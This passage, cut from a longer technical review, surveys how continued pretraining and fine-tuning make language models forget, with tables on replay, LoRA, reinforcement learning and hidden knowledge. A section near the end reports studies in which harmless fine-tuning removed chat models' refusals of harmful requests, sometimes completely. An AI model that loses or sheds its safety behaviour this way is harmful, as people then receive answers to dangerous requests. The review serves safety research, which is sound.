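| 5% | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
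| 25% | – | – | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| From scratch on both | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.26 | 1.25 |

With 1% replay, the SlimPajama runs avoided two-thirds of the forgetting and the German runs about half. With 5% replay, these figures rose to 78% and 71%, whereas 5% replay prevents only 11% of the forgetting in the three-word example. English and German are easy to tell apart, so context probably explains much of the difference.

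Replay raised the loss on the new corpus only slightly. The increase was at most 0.02 nats with replay shares of up to 10%, and with 50% replay it was 0.04 nats on SlimPajama and 0.11 on German. With 50% replay, the updated models' average loss on the two corpora matched or was slightly below that of the models trained from scratch, even though the updated models saw only half as much new text. Training from scratch also took 600 or 500 billion tokens, while updating an existing model took 300 or 200 billion.

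The researchers chose 5% replay for SlimPajama and 25% for German in their benchmark comparisons. They repeated the SlimPajama experiment with a model of about 10 billion parameters. The table gives average scores on English benchmarks.

| Model and new corpus | Start | No replay | With replay | From scratch on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405M, SlimPajama | 34.0 | 34.9 | 35.1 | 34.3 |
| 10B, SlimPajama | 43.5 | 47.5 | 47.7 | 48.0 |
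| 405M, German | 34.0 | 29.2 | 32.5 | 32.4 |

On the mild shift, replay hardly changed the benchmark averages. The 10B model's loss on the Pile rose by 0.23 nats without replay and by 0.04 with it, but its average score rose by about 4 points either way. On the strong shift, replay recovered 3.3 of the 4.8 points that the model had lost in English, and it barely lowered the score on the German version of HellaSwag (31.0 with replay, 31.2 without).

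The 10B model trained from scratch has the highest average only because of MMLU, where it scored 37.8 and the replay model scored 28.8. Over the other 12 scores, the replay model is 0.4 points ahead. The researchers suspect that the MMLU gap comes from the limited amount of training data, but both models had processed about 600 billion tokens from the same two corpora, so the order of the data, or chance, must have mattered too.

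The researchers also tried training on SlimPajama one source at a time. This did poorly, and they recommend updating a general-purpose model on a mixture of sources where possible. They mention two other projects that used much larger replay shares. DeepSeek used 30% when it trained DeepSeek-V2 on 6 trillion more tokens, and another team used 60% over 50 billion tokens of high-quality text.

### Formulas for choosing the share

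Trying many replay shares at full scale is expensive, so some researchers fit a formula to smaller runs. Que, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, predict the loss as

L(N, D, r) = E + A/N^α + B × r^η/D^β + C/(r + ε)^γ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the continued pretraining, and r is the share of the training text that comes from the corpus on which the loss is measured. The other letters are constants, which are fitted separately for general and specialist text. The last term shrinks as r grows, steeply at first, and the small constant ε keeps it finite when r is zero.

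They fitted the formula to Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 1.8 and 4 billion parameters. The specialist text covered six fields, including law, medicine and music, and they tried nine mixtures for each field, from all general text to all specialist text. The formula explained more than 97% of the variation in loss. It also accurately predicted the loss on general text of a 7-billion-parameter model that they had not used in the fit, when general text made up 20% of the mixture.

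According to the survey *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025), the usual way to choose a share from such a formula is to minimise the predicted specialist loss while keeping the general loss within a limit. More specialist text normally lowers the specialist loss, so this amounts to using as little replay as the limit allows. In the Pile experiments, limiting the rise in Pile loss to 0.1 nats would require about 1% replay for SlimPajama and between 25% and 50% for German. With a limit of 0.3 nats, 10% would be enough for German.

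Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CMR Scaling Law*, define the *critical mixture ratio* as the largest share of specialist text for which the general loss stops rising at some point in the run and finishes within a chosen tolerance of where it started. They pretrained their own models on Chinese, English and code, then trained them on 20 billion more tokens of mixed general and financial text. The predicted critical ratio was 29.8% for a model with 460 million parameters and 34.9% for one twice that size. For academic papers, which were more common than financial text in the original corpus, the smaller model's predicted ratio was 36.7%.

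These ratios leave 63% to 70% of the training for replay, far more than the 5% and 25% used in the Pile experiments. The short runs may be part of the reason. The general loss tended to rise at first and then fall, so a longer run might have met the condition with less replay. Gu and colleagues also held the learning rate constant after warm-up, so their models missed the drop in loss that a final decay brings. A critical ratio therefore depends on the training plan and the tolerance as well as on the two corpora.

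Both formulas predict loss, which is an unreliable guide to benchmark scores when the training data change. They also require a set of trial runs for each new field. Que and colleagues reduce the compute this takes by adding a term for how easily a model learns the field, which they estimate from the starting loss and how quickly it falls. They report that a new field then needs only about 1% of the usual training compute, but they fitted the formula to four fields and tested it on only two others.

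### Adjusting replay during training

A fixed share of original data means the same amount of replay whether or not the model is forgetting. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the share change during training. At each step, the method scores a pool of old and new passages and trains on the highest-scoring half. An old passage's score is the rise in its loss since training began. A new passage's score is its current loss minus its loss under a reference model already trained on the new corpus.

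Suppose an old passage's loss has risen from 1.00 to 1.05, and a new passage has a loss of 1.90, compared with 1.70 under the reference model. Their scores are the differences, 0.05 and 0.20, so the new passage has priority. Once the model has learned most of the new passage and that passage's score has fallen to 0.03, the old passage has priority. In the experiments, the replay share began at zero and reached 19% to 32% by the end of training.

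Thede and colleagues trained NVIDIA's Nemotron 12B on German and used the model's actual pretraining data for replay. Each run had 12.5 billion tokens. The last column averages the drops in score across four groups of benchmarks, counting any gain as zero.

| Replay | German loss | Rise in general loss | Fall in benchmark scores, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.793 | 0.407 | 9.6 |
| Fixed, 17% | 1.810 | 0.122 | 6.7 |
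| Fixed, 32% | 1.813 | 0.077 | 4.9 |
| Fixed, 65% | 1.872 | 0.051 | 2.9 |
| On demand, 24% on average | 1.788 | 0.073 | 5.0 |

In this experiment, replay greatly reduced the drop in benchmark scores, but even 65% replay did not eliminate it. The higher German loss at 65% seems to come almost entirely from the smaller amount of German text. When Thede and colleagues roughly doubled the length of that run, the model reached a German loss of 1.808 after 8.7 billion German tokens. The run with 32% replay reached 1.813 after 8.5 billion, so the additional general text did no visible harm to the model's German.

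With replay on demand, the model forgot about as much as with fixed replay at 32% and learned slightly more German. The method's advantage was smaller on legal text, where benchmark scores fell by 4.9 points with an average of 21% replay, compared with 5.5 points at a fixed 20%. These are single runs, so such a small difference could be chance. The method's main benefit may be that it removes the need to find a good share of replay data by trial and error.

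It also replays more of the text that the model would otherwise forget. The kinds of text that the model forgot most without replay appeared up to 2.1 times as often as their share of the pool would predict, while mathematics textbooks, which it remembered well, appeared less often. In a test with the same average replay share, choosing the best passages from the old and new corpora together worked better than choosing them separately from each.

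The method needs extra compute to score twice as many passages as it trains on, and it needs a reference model trained beforehand. Smaller models can do some of this work. Thede and colleagues recorded the passages a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model chose, then trained a 35-billion-parameter model on the same sequence. The larger model's general loss rose by 0.024 nats, compared with 0.483 without replay. But fixed replay at 32% did almost as well, with a rise of 0.027.

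### When replay improves the new task

Replay can even help a model learn the new text if there is very little of it. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained 150-million-parameter models on C4 and then on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. Ordinary fine-tuning would need from 1.09 times (for code) to 1.87 times as much new data to match the loss they reached with replay.

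They suggest that replay helps because it slightly reduces an instability in the first steps of fine-tuning and may stop the model from overfitting a small dataset. The benefit disappeared when they had already put 75% of the new data into pretraining. Using one learning-rate schedule across both stages, without a restart, helped much more than replay. It was worth between 2.8 and 9.9 times as much data.

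Kotha and Liang also trained Llama 3.1 8B on 200 million tokens of Basque, with SlimPajama as replay. Accuracy on a Basque test of everyday cause and effect rose by up to 2 points. When they trained a chat version of the model to navigate websites, adding general instructions and answers raised its accuracy by up to 4.5 points, from 32.9%. In both cases they added the replay without removing any new data, so a 50% replay share doubled the amount of training. The result is most relevant to people with little data and spare compute.

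### Introducing the new text gradually

Developers who control the original pretraining can start mixing in specialist text before it ends, which is called *midtraining*. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) compared this with switching abruptly to specialist text. They pretrained small models on 128 billion tokens, mostly from C4. In one version, program code made up 20% of the text after the first 12.6 billion tokens. In another, the model trained only on C4 for the first 83 billion tokens and only on code after that. They then fine-tuned each model on Python and measured its loss on Python and C4.

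| 160-million-parameter model | Python loss | C4 loss |
|---|---|---|
| C4 only | 2.314 | 5.254 |
| 20% code, from early on | 2.134 | 5.079 |
| Complete switch to code | 2.219 | 5.369 |

The gradual version did better on both measures, even though it trained on about 23 billion tokens of code, compared with 45 billion for the sudden switch. The sudden switch improved performance on Python but left the model worse on C4 than if it had trained on no extra code before fine-tuning.

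The gradual version also started training on code 70 billion tokens earlier, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of mixing. In further tests, Liu and colleagues varied when the code was introduced and what share of the mixture it made up. A mixture with 80% code gave the best Python loss when introduced early, but did worse than one with 10% code when introduced at 105 billion tokens. They think models become less adaptable as pretraining goes on. The falling learning rate could also explain why late code helped less, though it doesn't easily explain why a larger share of late code did worse.

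The added text also has to resemble the final task. In a one-billion-parameter model, mixing in code lowered the Python loss from 2.174 to 1.888, while mixing in mathematics left it almost unchanged at 2.175.

### When the original corpus is secret

Most people who train an open model further cannot use its original corpus, but they can use similar public text. The pretraining data for Qwen3.5 are unavailable, so Thede and colleagues used Nemotron's data as a substitute. They also tested weight averaging, which requires no old text. They trained the model without replay and averaged each of its parameters with the same parameter in the starting model. The table gives the results for the 9-billion-parameter model on German.

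| Method | German loss | Rise in loss on the substitute text | Fall in benchmark scores, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 1.793 | 0.420 | 10.8 |
| 17% substitute text | 1.796 | 0.035 | 5.2 |
| 32% substitute text | 1.807 | 0.019 | 3.9 |
| 65% substitute text | 1.867 | 0.007 | 2.9 |
| Average with 80% new weights | 1.809 | 0.292 | 5.1 |
| Average with 60% new weights | 1.853 | 0.188 | 2.0 |
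| Average with 40% new weights | 1.938 | 0.091 | 0.6 |

A 17% share of the substitute text halved the benchmark losses and raised the German loss by only 0.003 nats. Nemotron's benchmark losses fell by less than a third with the same share of its own pretraining data, although the two models differ too much for a direct comparison. In the Basque experiments by Elhady and colleagues, English text also substituted for an unavailable corpus and helped the models keep their ability to learn from examples in a prompt.

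The loss on a substitute corpus can understate forgetting. Qwen had never fully learned Nemotron's data, so training on that data could lower the loss by teaching the model new material even as it forgot other things. Making Nemotron's data 17% of the training mix reduced the rise in loss by 92%, but reduced the fall in benchmark scores by only 52%. Replay on demand uses this loss to choose passages, and on Qwen it did worse than a fixed 17% share, with benchmark scores falling 6.1 points. The gap was largest in reasoning and mathematics.

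A model can also generate its own replay text. Marek and colleagues trained a tiny model on four arithmetic tasks, and with self-generated examples it retained all four. The study used only very small models, so it is weak evidence for how well the method would work on Gemma. The method needs no access to the old data, but generating the text takes compute. Replaying 5% in a run of 60 billion tokens would require generating 3 billion tokens. The samples may also leave out rare facts, which replay then can't protect.

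Distillation from the starting model avoids the problem with the loss on substitute text. It penalises any change from the starting model's predictions, so the penalty is lowest when the predictions have not changed, whatever text the researchers use. Thede and colleagues describe this option but did not test it, because it requires storing the starting model's probabilities or recomputing them during training. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, one passage of 4,096 tokens has about 614 million probabilities, whereas their own method stores only one number per passage.

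Distillation can also limit how well a model learns the new data. In the Spanish experiments by Marek and colleagues, a strong distillation penalty kept some of the small models from learning Spanish well enough.

Weight averaging works because forgetting grows slowly at first as the parameters move away from the starting model, while most of the learning comes early. If both losses are parabolas along the line between the two models, going 60% of the way causes 36% of the forgetting and brings 84% of the improvement. For Qwen, the measured figures were 45% and 84%, so the parabolas are a fairly good approximation.

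Thede and colleagues judge averaging worse than replay. It clearly is on general loss, but the benchmark results are mixed. An average with 60% new weights had a lower German loss and smaller benchmark drops than 65% replay. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, however, an average with 80% new weights lost 12.2 points on benchmarks, while 32% replay lost 7.9 at almost the same German loss. Averaging takes almost no compute, so anyone who still has both sets of weights can test several proportions after training. It might also help an already damaged model, such as the one trained on viral tweets, which more training on clean text only partly repaired.

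## Fine-tuning that erodes abilities and trained behaviour

Fine-tuning can harm a model more than continued pretraining does, even when it uses far less text. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained some copies of Llama 2 7B on up to 20 billion tokens of Python files, as in continued pretraining, and others on 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers, repeated up to 16 times. They then averaged each model's accuracy on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge. The average was 54.5 after 20 billion tokens of Python files and 41.4 after fine-tuning on the questions and answers, which came to at most 1.2 billion tokens with repeats.

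The causes of forgetting in continued pretraining, such as the lack of old text, large training steps and possibly very long pretraining, also apply to fine-tuning. But fine-tuning data are narrower, and a model often trains on them several times. The starting model is also usually a chat model, which can lose trained behaviour as well as knowledge.

The training objective may differ too. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to predict answers from a prepared dataset, using the same kind of loss as pretraining. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

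### Facts missing from the training set

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, tracked a model's knowledge of individual facts during fine-tuning. The facts were identifiers from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of terms biologists use to describe what genes do. Each term has a seven-digit identifier, such as GO:0005739 for "mitochondrion". They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the identifiers of 400 terms and, after each of 20 passes through the data, tested it on terms from the training set and on 400 others.

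Before training, the model gave the correct identifier for only 43 of the 800 terms, 22 in the training set and 21 outside it. During training, it got 24 of those 43 wrong at least once. At any given point, the risk that a still-correct answer would turn wrong was about a tenth as high for terms in the training set as for terms outside it (95% confidence interval, 3% to 32%). The training set repeated the correct answers for its terms, which works like replay.

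This test probably exaggerates how much ordinary knowledge fine-tuning destroys. One wrong digit makes an identifier wrong, and an answer counted as lost after a single mistake, even if a later pass restored it. The model also corrected 22 of the 379 untrained terms it got wrong at the start, at least temporarily. At most 21 untrained terms could have gone from right to wrong, so the overall score on untrained terms may have barely changed even though individual answers changed.

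Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also tested whether the model was less likely to lose facts it knew more firmly. Before training, they sampled 50 answers for each term and checked whether any was correct. This predicted which new facts the model would learn quickly, but not which old ones it would lose. With only 43 old facts, though, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction.

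### How far the model's answers shift

Models tend to forget more when fine-tuning changes their answers more. In *Continually Post-Training Small Models via Synthetic Self-Distillation*, Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B separately on 23 datasets, each cut to 2.5 million tokens of answers. Eighteen of the datasets covered mathematics or reasoning, and five covered code or general instructions. The researchers measured how much the model's outputs changed as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its outputs after and before training, and measured forgetting on five benchmarks of science, general knowledge and programming.

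The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings instead of raw values, was −0.85. It appears to be negative because Koh and colleagues used the change in score, where a loss is a negative number. Larger shifts therefore tended to come with larger falls in score.

The 23 datasets differ in many ways, so the researchers also compared three sets of answers to the same kind of mathematical problem. The first contained the full reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model, the second contained only R1's final solutions, and the third contained correct solutions that Qwen had written itself. Qwen's own solutions caused the smallest shift and gave the best scores in both mathematics and programming, while R1's full reasoning gave the worst scores in both. The answers still differed in length and style, so the shift may not be the only cause of the differences in scores.

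A model can't learn to solve problems it always gets wrong by training on its own solutions. Koh and colleagues therefore used a somewhat larger Qwen model to reword the dataset's answers, and kept a reworded answer only if its final result was still correct. Averaged across three small Qwen models and four training sets, ordinary fine-tuning raised the score on the new task from 34.2 to 52.2 and lowered the score on 14 other benchmarks from 42.8 to 40.5. Fine-tuning on the reworded answers raised the new-task score further, to 56.4, and lowered the score on the other benchmarks only to 41.7, about half the drop.

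### Learning from the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning usually keeps the shift small because the model trains on its own answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They trained dozens of models with reinforcement learning and dozens with supervised fine-tuning to find each method's best trade-offs. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, the reinforcement learning models kept nearly all of their performance on six older benchmarks, while the supervised models lost much more.

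A small example shows why. Suppose a model answers a question with A 50% of the time, B 40% and C 10%, and both B and C are correct. In an idealised case, reinforcement learning removes A and keeps the ratio of B to C the same, which gives 80% B and 20% C. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all the distributions that are always correct, this is the closest to the starting model. Its KL divergence from the starting model is 0.69 nats. Training on a dataset that always gives C as the answer can also make the model always correct, but the divergence is then 2.30 nats.

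Shenfeld and colleagues then tested whether the answers or the algorithm made the difference, and found that the choice of answers mattered more. They trained a small network to recognise clothes and handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit was a correct label for a picture of an even digit, so there were many ways to get every picture right. When they calculated the correct labels closest to the network's existing answers and used them for supervised training, the network forgot less about clothes than it did with reinforcement learning.

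In this toy task, the KL divergence from the starting network explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the parameter changes explained only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure used, which makes sense if changes in some directions do far more harm than others. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the divergence only on prompts from the new task, and they say they don't know why it should predict the loss of unrelated abilities.

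The answers also have to come from a fairly recent version of the model. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. Supervised training on the starting model's own correct answers caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning did for a similar gain. Generating new answers at the start of each pass removed much of the difference. As the model changes during training, the starting model's answers become less typical of what it would now write.

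This result is consistent with the success of Qwen's own solutions in mathematics. Koh and colleagues compared those solutions with another model's answers, while Chen and colleagues compared the starting model's answers with newly generated ones. Together, the experiments suggest that a model's old answers are better training data than another model's, and that newly generated answers are better than old ones.

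### The theory and its limits

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan explain the difference with their idealised model, in which supervised training on new data alone drives β, the weight on old behaviour, to zero. For reinforcement learning, they assume a target in which old behaviour has a share α. If the two kinds of behaviour don't overlap, the loss from having the wrong share is

β log(β/α) + (1 − β) log[(1 − β)/(1 − α)]

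This is zero only when β equals α, so the model keeps the old behaviour. What it has learned about that behaviour also stays almost unchanged. Only outputs that could belong to either behaviour can change it, and these become exponentially rarer as the two grow more distinct.

However, the comparison favours reinforcement learning because, by assumption, the reinforcement learning target includes the old behaviour and the supervised target doesn't. In practice, a penalty for moving away from the starting model usually adds the old behaviour to the target. Shenfeld and colleagues used no such penalty and still saw little forgetting, so this theory can't fully explain their result. Chen and colleagues also found that removing the penalty usually made little difference, although it mattered when they trained Llama models to follow instructions.

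Reinforcement learning can even cause more forgetting than supervised training if the model can't represent the old and new behaviour separately. Chen and colleagues simulated this with bell curves. When the simulated model had one curve for each behaviour, supervised training reduced its overlap with the old behaviour by 0.12, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged. When the model had only one curve to cover both, the overlap fell by 0.64 with supervised training and by 0.70 with reinforcement learning. Large language models probably resemble the first case, but a small or heavily trained model with little spare capacity might resemble the second.

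Chance can also cause forgetting, because the model learns only from the answers it produces. If old behaviour makes up 1% of its outputs, a batch of 64 answers has a 53% chance of containing none of it. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that replay prevents this by putting old examples into the batches. They also find that a method that strongly favours the highest-reward answers can erase the old behaviour if the penalty for diverging from the starting model is too weak.

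*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that a small KL divergence on the old task's prompts limits how much performance the model can lose on that task. But standard methods calculate the KL penalty only on prompts from the new task, so a model could stay close to its starting point on mathematics problems and still change how it answers medical questions.

Models that score similarly on a single measure of shift can also differ in how much they retain. In a small experiment, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compares a supervised model with one that learned from a teacher's corrections to its own outputs. The two had shifted by almost the same amount (a maximum mean discrepancy of 0.0109), but the retention ratio was 0.83 for the supervised model and 0.95 for the other. This agrees with the other studies that training on a model's own outputs helps,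 but not that the size of the shift explains the benefit.

### Low-rank adapters

Another way to limit forgetting is to restrict how the parameters can change. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each original weight matrix W and learns an addition to it:

W + (α/r) × BA

B and A are thin matrices, r is the rank of their product, and α here is a scaling constant. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 16 means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8% as many. Many people use LoRA simply because it needs less memory.

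Biderman and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on code and mathematics. The table gives each method's best score on the new skill (HumanEval for code and GSM8K for mathematics) and its average on the three general benchmarks. The LoRA results use rank 256, except the general score after training on programming questions, which uses rank 64.

| Training text | New skill, LoRA | New skill, full | General, LoRA | General, full |
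|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python files | 22.4 | 26.3 | 61.7 | 54.5 |
| Programming questions | 49.8 | 49.7 | 50.9 | 41.4 |
| Mathematical web pages | 20.3 | 29.3 | 61.6 | 61.3 |
| Mathematical questions | 63.4 | 64.2 | 56.7 | 55.9 |

LoRA preserved much more general ability than full fine-tuning after training on code, but hardly any more after training on mathematics. It also learned far less from the mathematical web pages. Those pages are mostly English prose, which may be why even full fine-tuning on them did little damage. Higher ranks generally let the model learn more and forget more, so the rank gives rough control over both.

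*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) found that LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both performed equally well on the new task. Learning less therefore doesn't seem to fully explain why LoRA forgets less. But with some choices of learning rate and α, LoRA forgot more, even though accuracy on the new task was nearly the same.

Shuttleworth and colleagues trace much of LoRA's forgetting to *intruder dimensions*. A weight matrix can be broken down into directions, each with a strength. Full fine-tuning mostly adjusts the existing strong directions, while LoRA often adds strong new ones that resemble none of the originals. When the researchers weakened these intruder dimensions after training, the model got much better at predicting its pretraining text and lost little accuracy on the new task. LoRA models that learned several tasks in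 a row accumulated more intruder dimensions and tended to forget more of the earlier tasks.

Intruder dimensions can't be the whole explanation. They become rarer at very high ranks, where LoRA starts to resemble full fine-tuning, yet Biderman and colleagues found more forgetting as the rank increased. The two studies also measured different things, since Biderman and colleagues mostly varied the rank, while the study of intruder dimensions looked at which parts of a finished model caused the harm.

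LoRA alone does not reliably prevent forgetting. Models still forgot in both the Gene Ontology experiment and the 23-dataset comparison, which used it. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also finds a substantial loss with ordinary LoRA. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model reduced the loss by about 4 percentage points. A stronger penalty reduced forgetting further but made the model learn less, or learn more slowly. Estimating the penalty from a broader sample of old material worked better.

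### Refusals and instruction following

Fine-tuning can also weaken behaviour that developers have trained into a model. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that chat models refused fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless instruction data, though the effect was smaller than with harmful data. Similarly, in the tweet experiment by Xing and colleagues, even filtered web text made Llama's responses to harmful requests riskier. Someone who adapts a chat model to answer customers' questions could therefore make it less safe by accident.

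Very little fine-tuning can erode trained behaviour. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) repeated one of Qi's experiments with Llama 2 7B Chat, and the model's safety score on AdvBench's harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Safety training typically uses more than 100,000 examples, so Zheng and colleagues doubted that such a short run could have erased what the model had learned. They suspected that the model had only stopped applying what it knew.

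Instruction following can similarly disappear and return. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on eight tasks in turn, including mathematics, code completion and specialist questions. Accuracy on a task sometimes dropped to zero and then recovered as the model trained on later ones. *Amuro & Char* (Sun and Dredze, 2024) also found that supervised fine-tuning made OLMo-1B very sensitive to the wording of test prompts, although longer pretraining reduced the problem. Some abilities that seem lost may therefore return with a different prompt.

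The methods that preserve knowledge may also help preserve refusals. Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets in their tests of forgetting. On average, reinforcement learning caused much smaller losses than supervised fine-tuning, but that average also covers mathematics and other skills, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit applied to safety.

Zheng and colleagues froze the model's lower layers, which their measurements had linked to the early loss of performance. In a test with invented facts, this raised accuracy on the old task after further training from 11% to 44%, while the other methods they tried without stored old data reached at most 22%. The model had scored nearly 100% before the further training, so freezing prevented only part of the damage. They report that freezing also helped preserve safety behaviour. Mixing in examples of the behaviour to be preserved, a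 form of replay, also helped.

### Abilities that are hidden or erased

The best evidence that a model can retain knowledge it no longer shows comes from experiments with invented facts, because researchers can control exactly what the model is trained on. Zheng and colleagues pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 fictional people and trained it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on facts about 20,000 new fictional people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

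The researchers took copies of the model at different points in training and briefly retrained them on half of the original questions. They then tested each copy on the other half, whose answers were not in the retraining data. Accuracy was still close to 100% for the copy taken just after the collapse and 96% for the copy taken at the end of training on the new people. The model had evidently kept nearly all the facts but stopped giving them as answers.

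*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) explains how training on new facts can hide old ones without erasing them. When all the new answers come from one group, such as a set of cities, training pushes the model's internal representations of many different questions in the same direction. This makes every answer in that group more likely, even for old questions. For example, suppose the correct answer to an old question is Boston, which scores 8, while the other old cities score at most 5 and the new cities at most 4. If training adds 5 to every new city's score, the highest-scoring one reaches 9 and beats Boston. Boston still ranks above all the other old cities, so the model has not lost the fact.

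In their small transformer, recall of old facts collapsed, partly recovered during further training on new facts alone, and then slowly declined. The recovery depends on a normalisation step that keeps the model's internal summaries at a fixed size. Because that size is fixed, a large shift shared across the summaries leaves less room for the details that distinguish one fact from another. Once the model has learned the details of the new facts, the shift interferes with them, so training reverses it, which also restores some recall of the old facts. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact build up and cause lasting damage.

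When Palit and colleagues mathematically removed the shared shift, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. Higher learning rates deepened the collapse, so some of the harm usually blamed on a high learning rate may be reversible. The shared shift is also another possible cause of an early dip in benchmark scores, although the researchers tested knowledge of facts rather than the broad abilities most benchmarks measure.

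The results were less consistent in OLMo 2 1B, a model pretrained on real text. Palit and colleagues fine-tuned it on facts about either invented people with randomly chosen details or real products and their manufacturers. In both cases, it stopped recalling many facts it had known before. Its recall of those facts partly recovered during training on the invented people but kept declining during training on the products.

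The researchers think this happens because the kind of product hints at its manufacturer. The name of a car model, for instance, suggests a carmaker. The shared shift therefore keeps helping the model give the new answers, so training doesn't reverse it. A random detail about an invented person provides no such hint. The two sets of facts also differ in other ways, and they tested only one pretrained model, so this explanation needs further testing.

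Palit and colleagues recovered most of the old facts in both runs by removing the single strongest direction from the change fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also lowered accuracy on the new facts, but the edited model still got more old facts right than an unedited model with the same accuracy on the new ones. As with intruder dimensions, a few strong directions seem to account for much of the forgetting.

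Few-shot benchmark scores can also miss useful abilities that a model gains during pretraining. Sun and Dredze fine-tuned OLMo-1B from checkpoints throughout its pretraining. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the pretrained model's few-shot score stayed flat as training went on, but after fine-tuning, later checkpoints did better than earlier ones.

The evidence for hidden refusals is weaker. After Llama 2's safety score had fallen to zero, Zheng and colleagues trained the model on ten harmful requests paired with refusals, and the score rose to about 99%. Such a quick recovery suggests that the model had kept much of its safety training. But it could also have simply learned to refuse requests in general. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. A better test would include harmless requests that sound dangerous,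 and kinds of harmful request that were not in the retraining examples.
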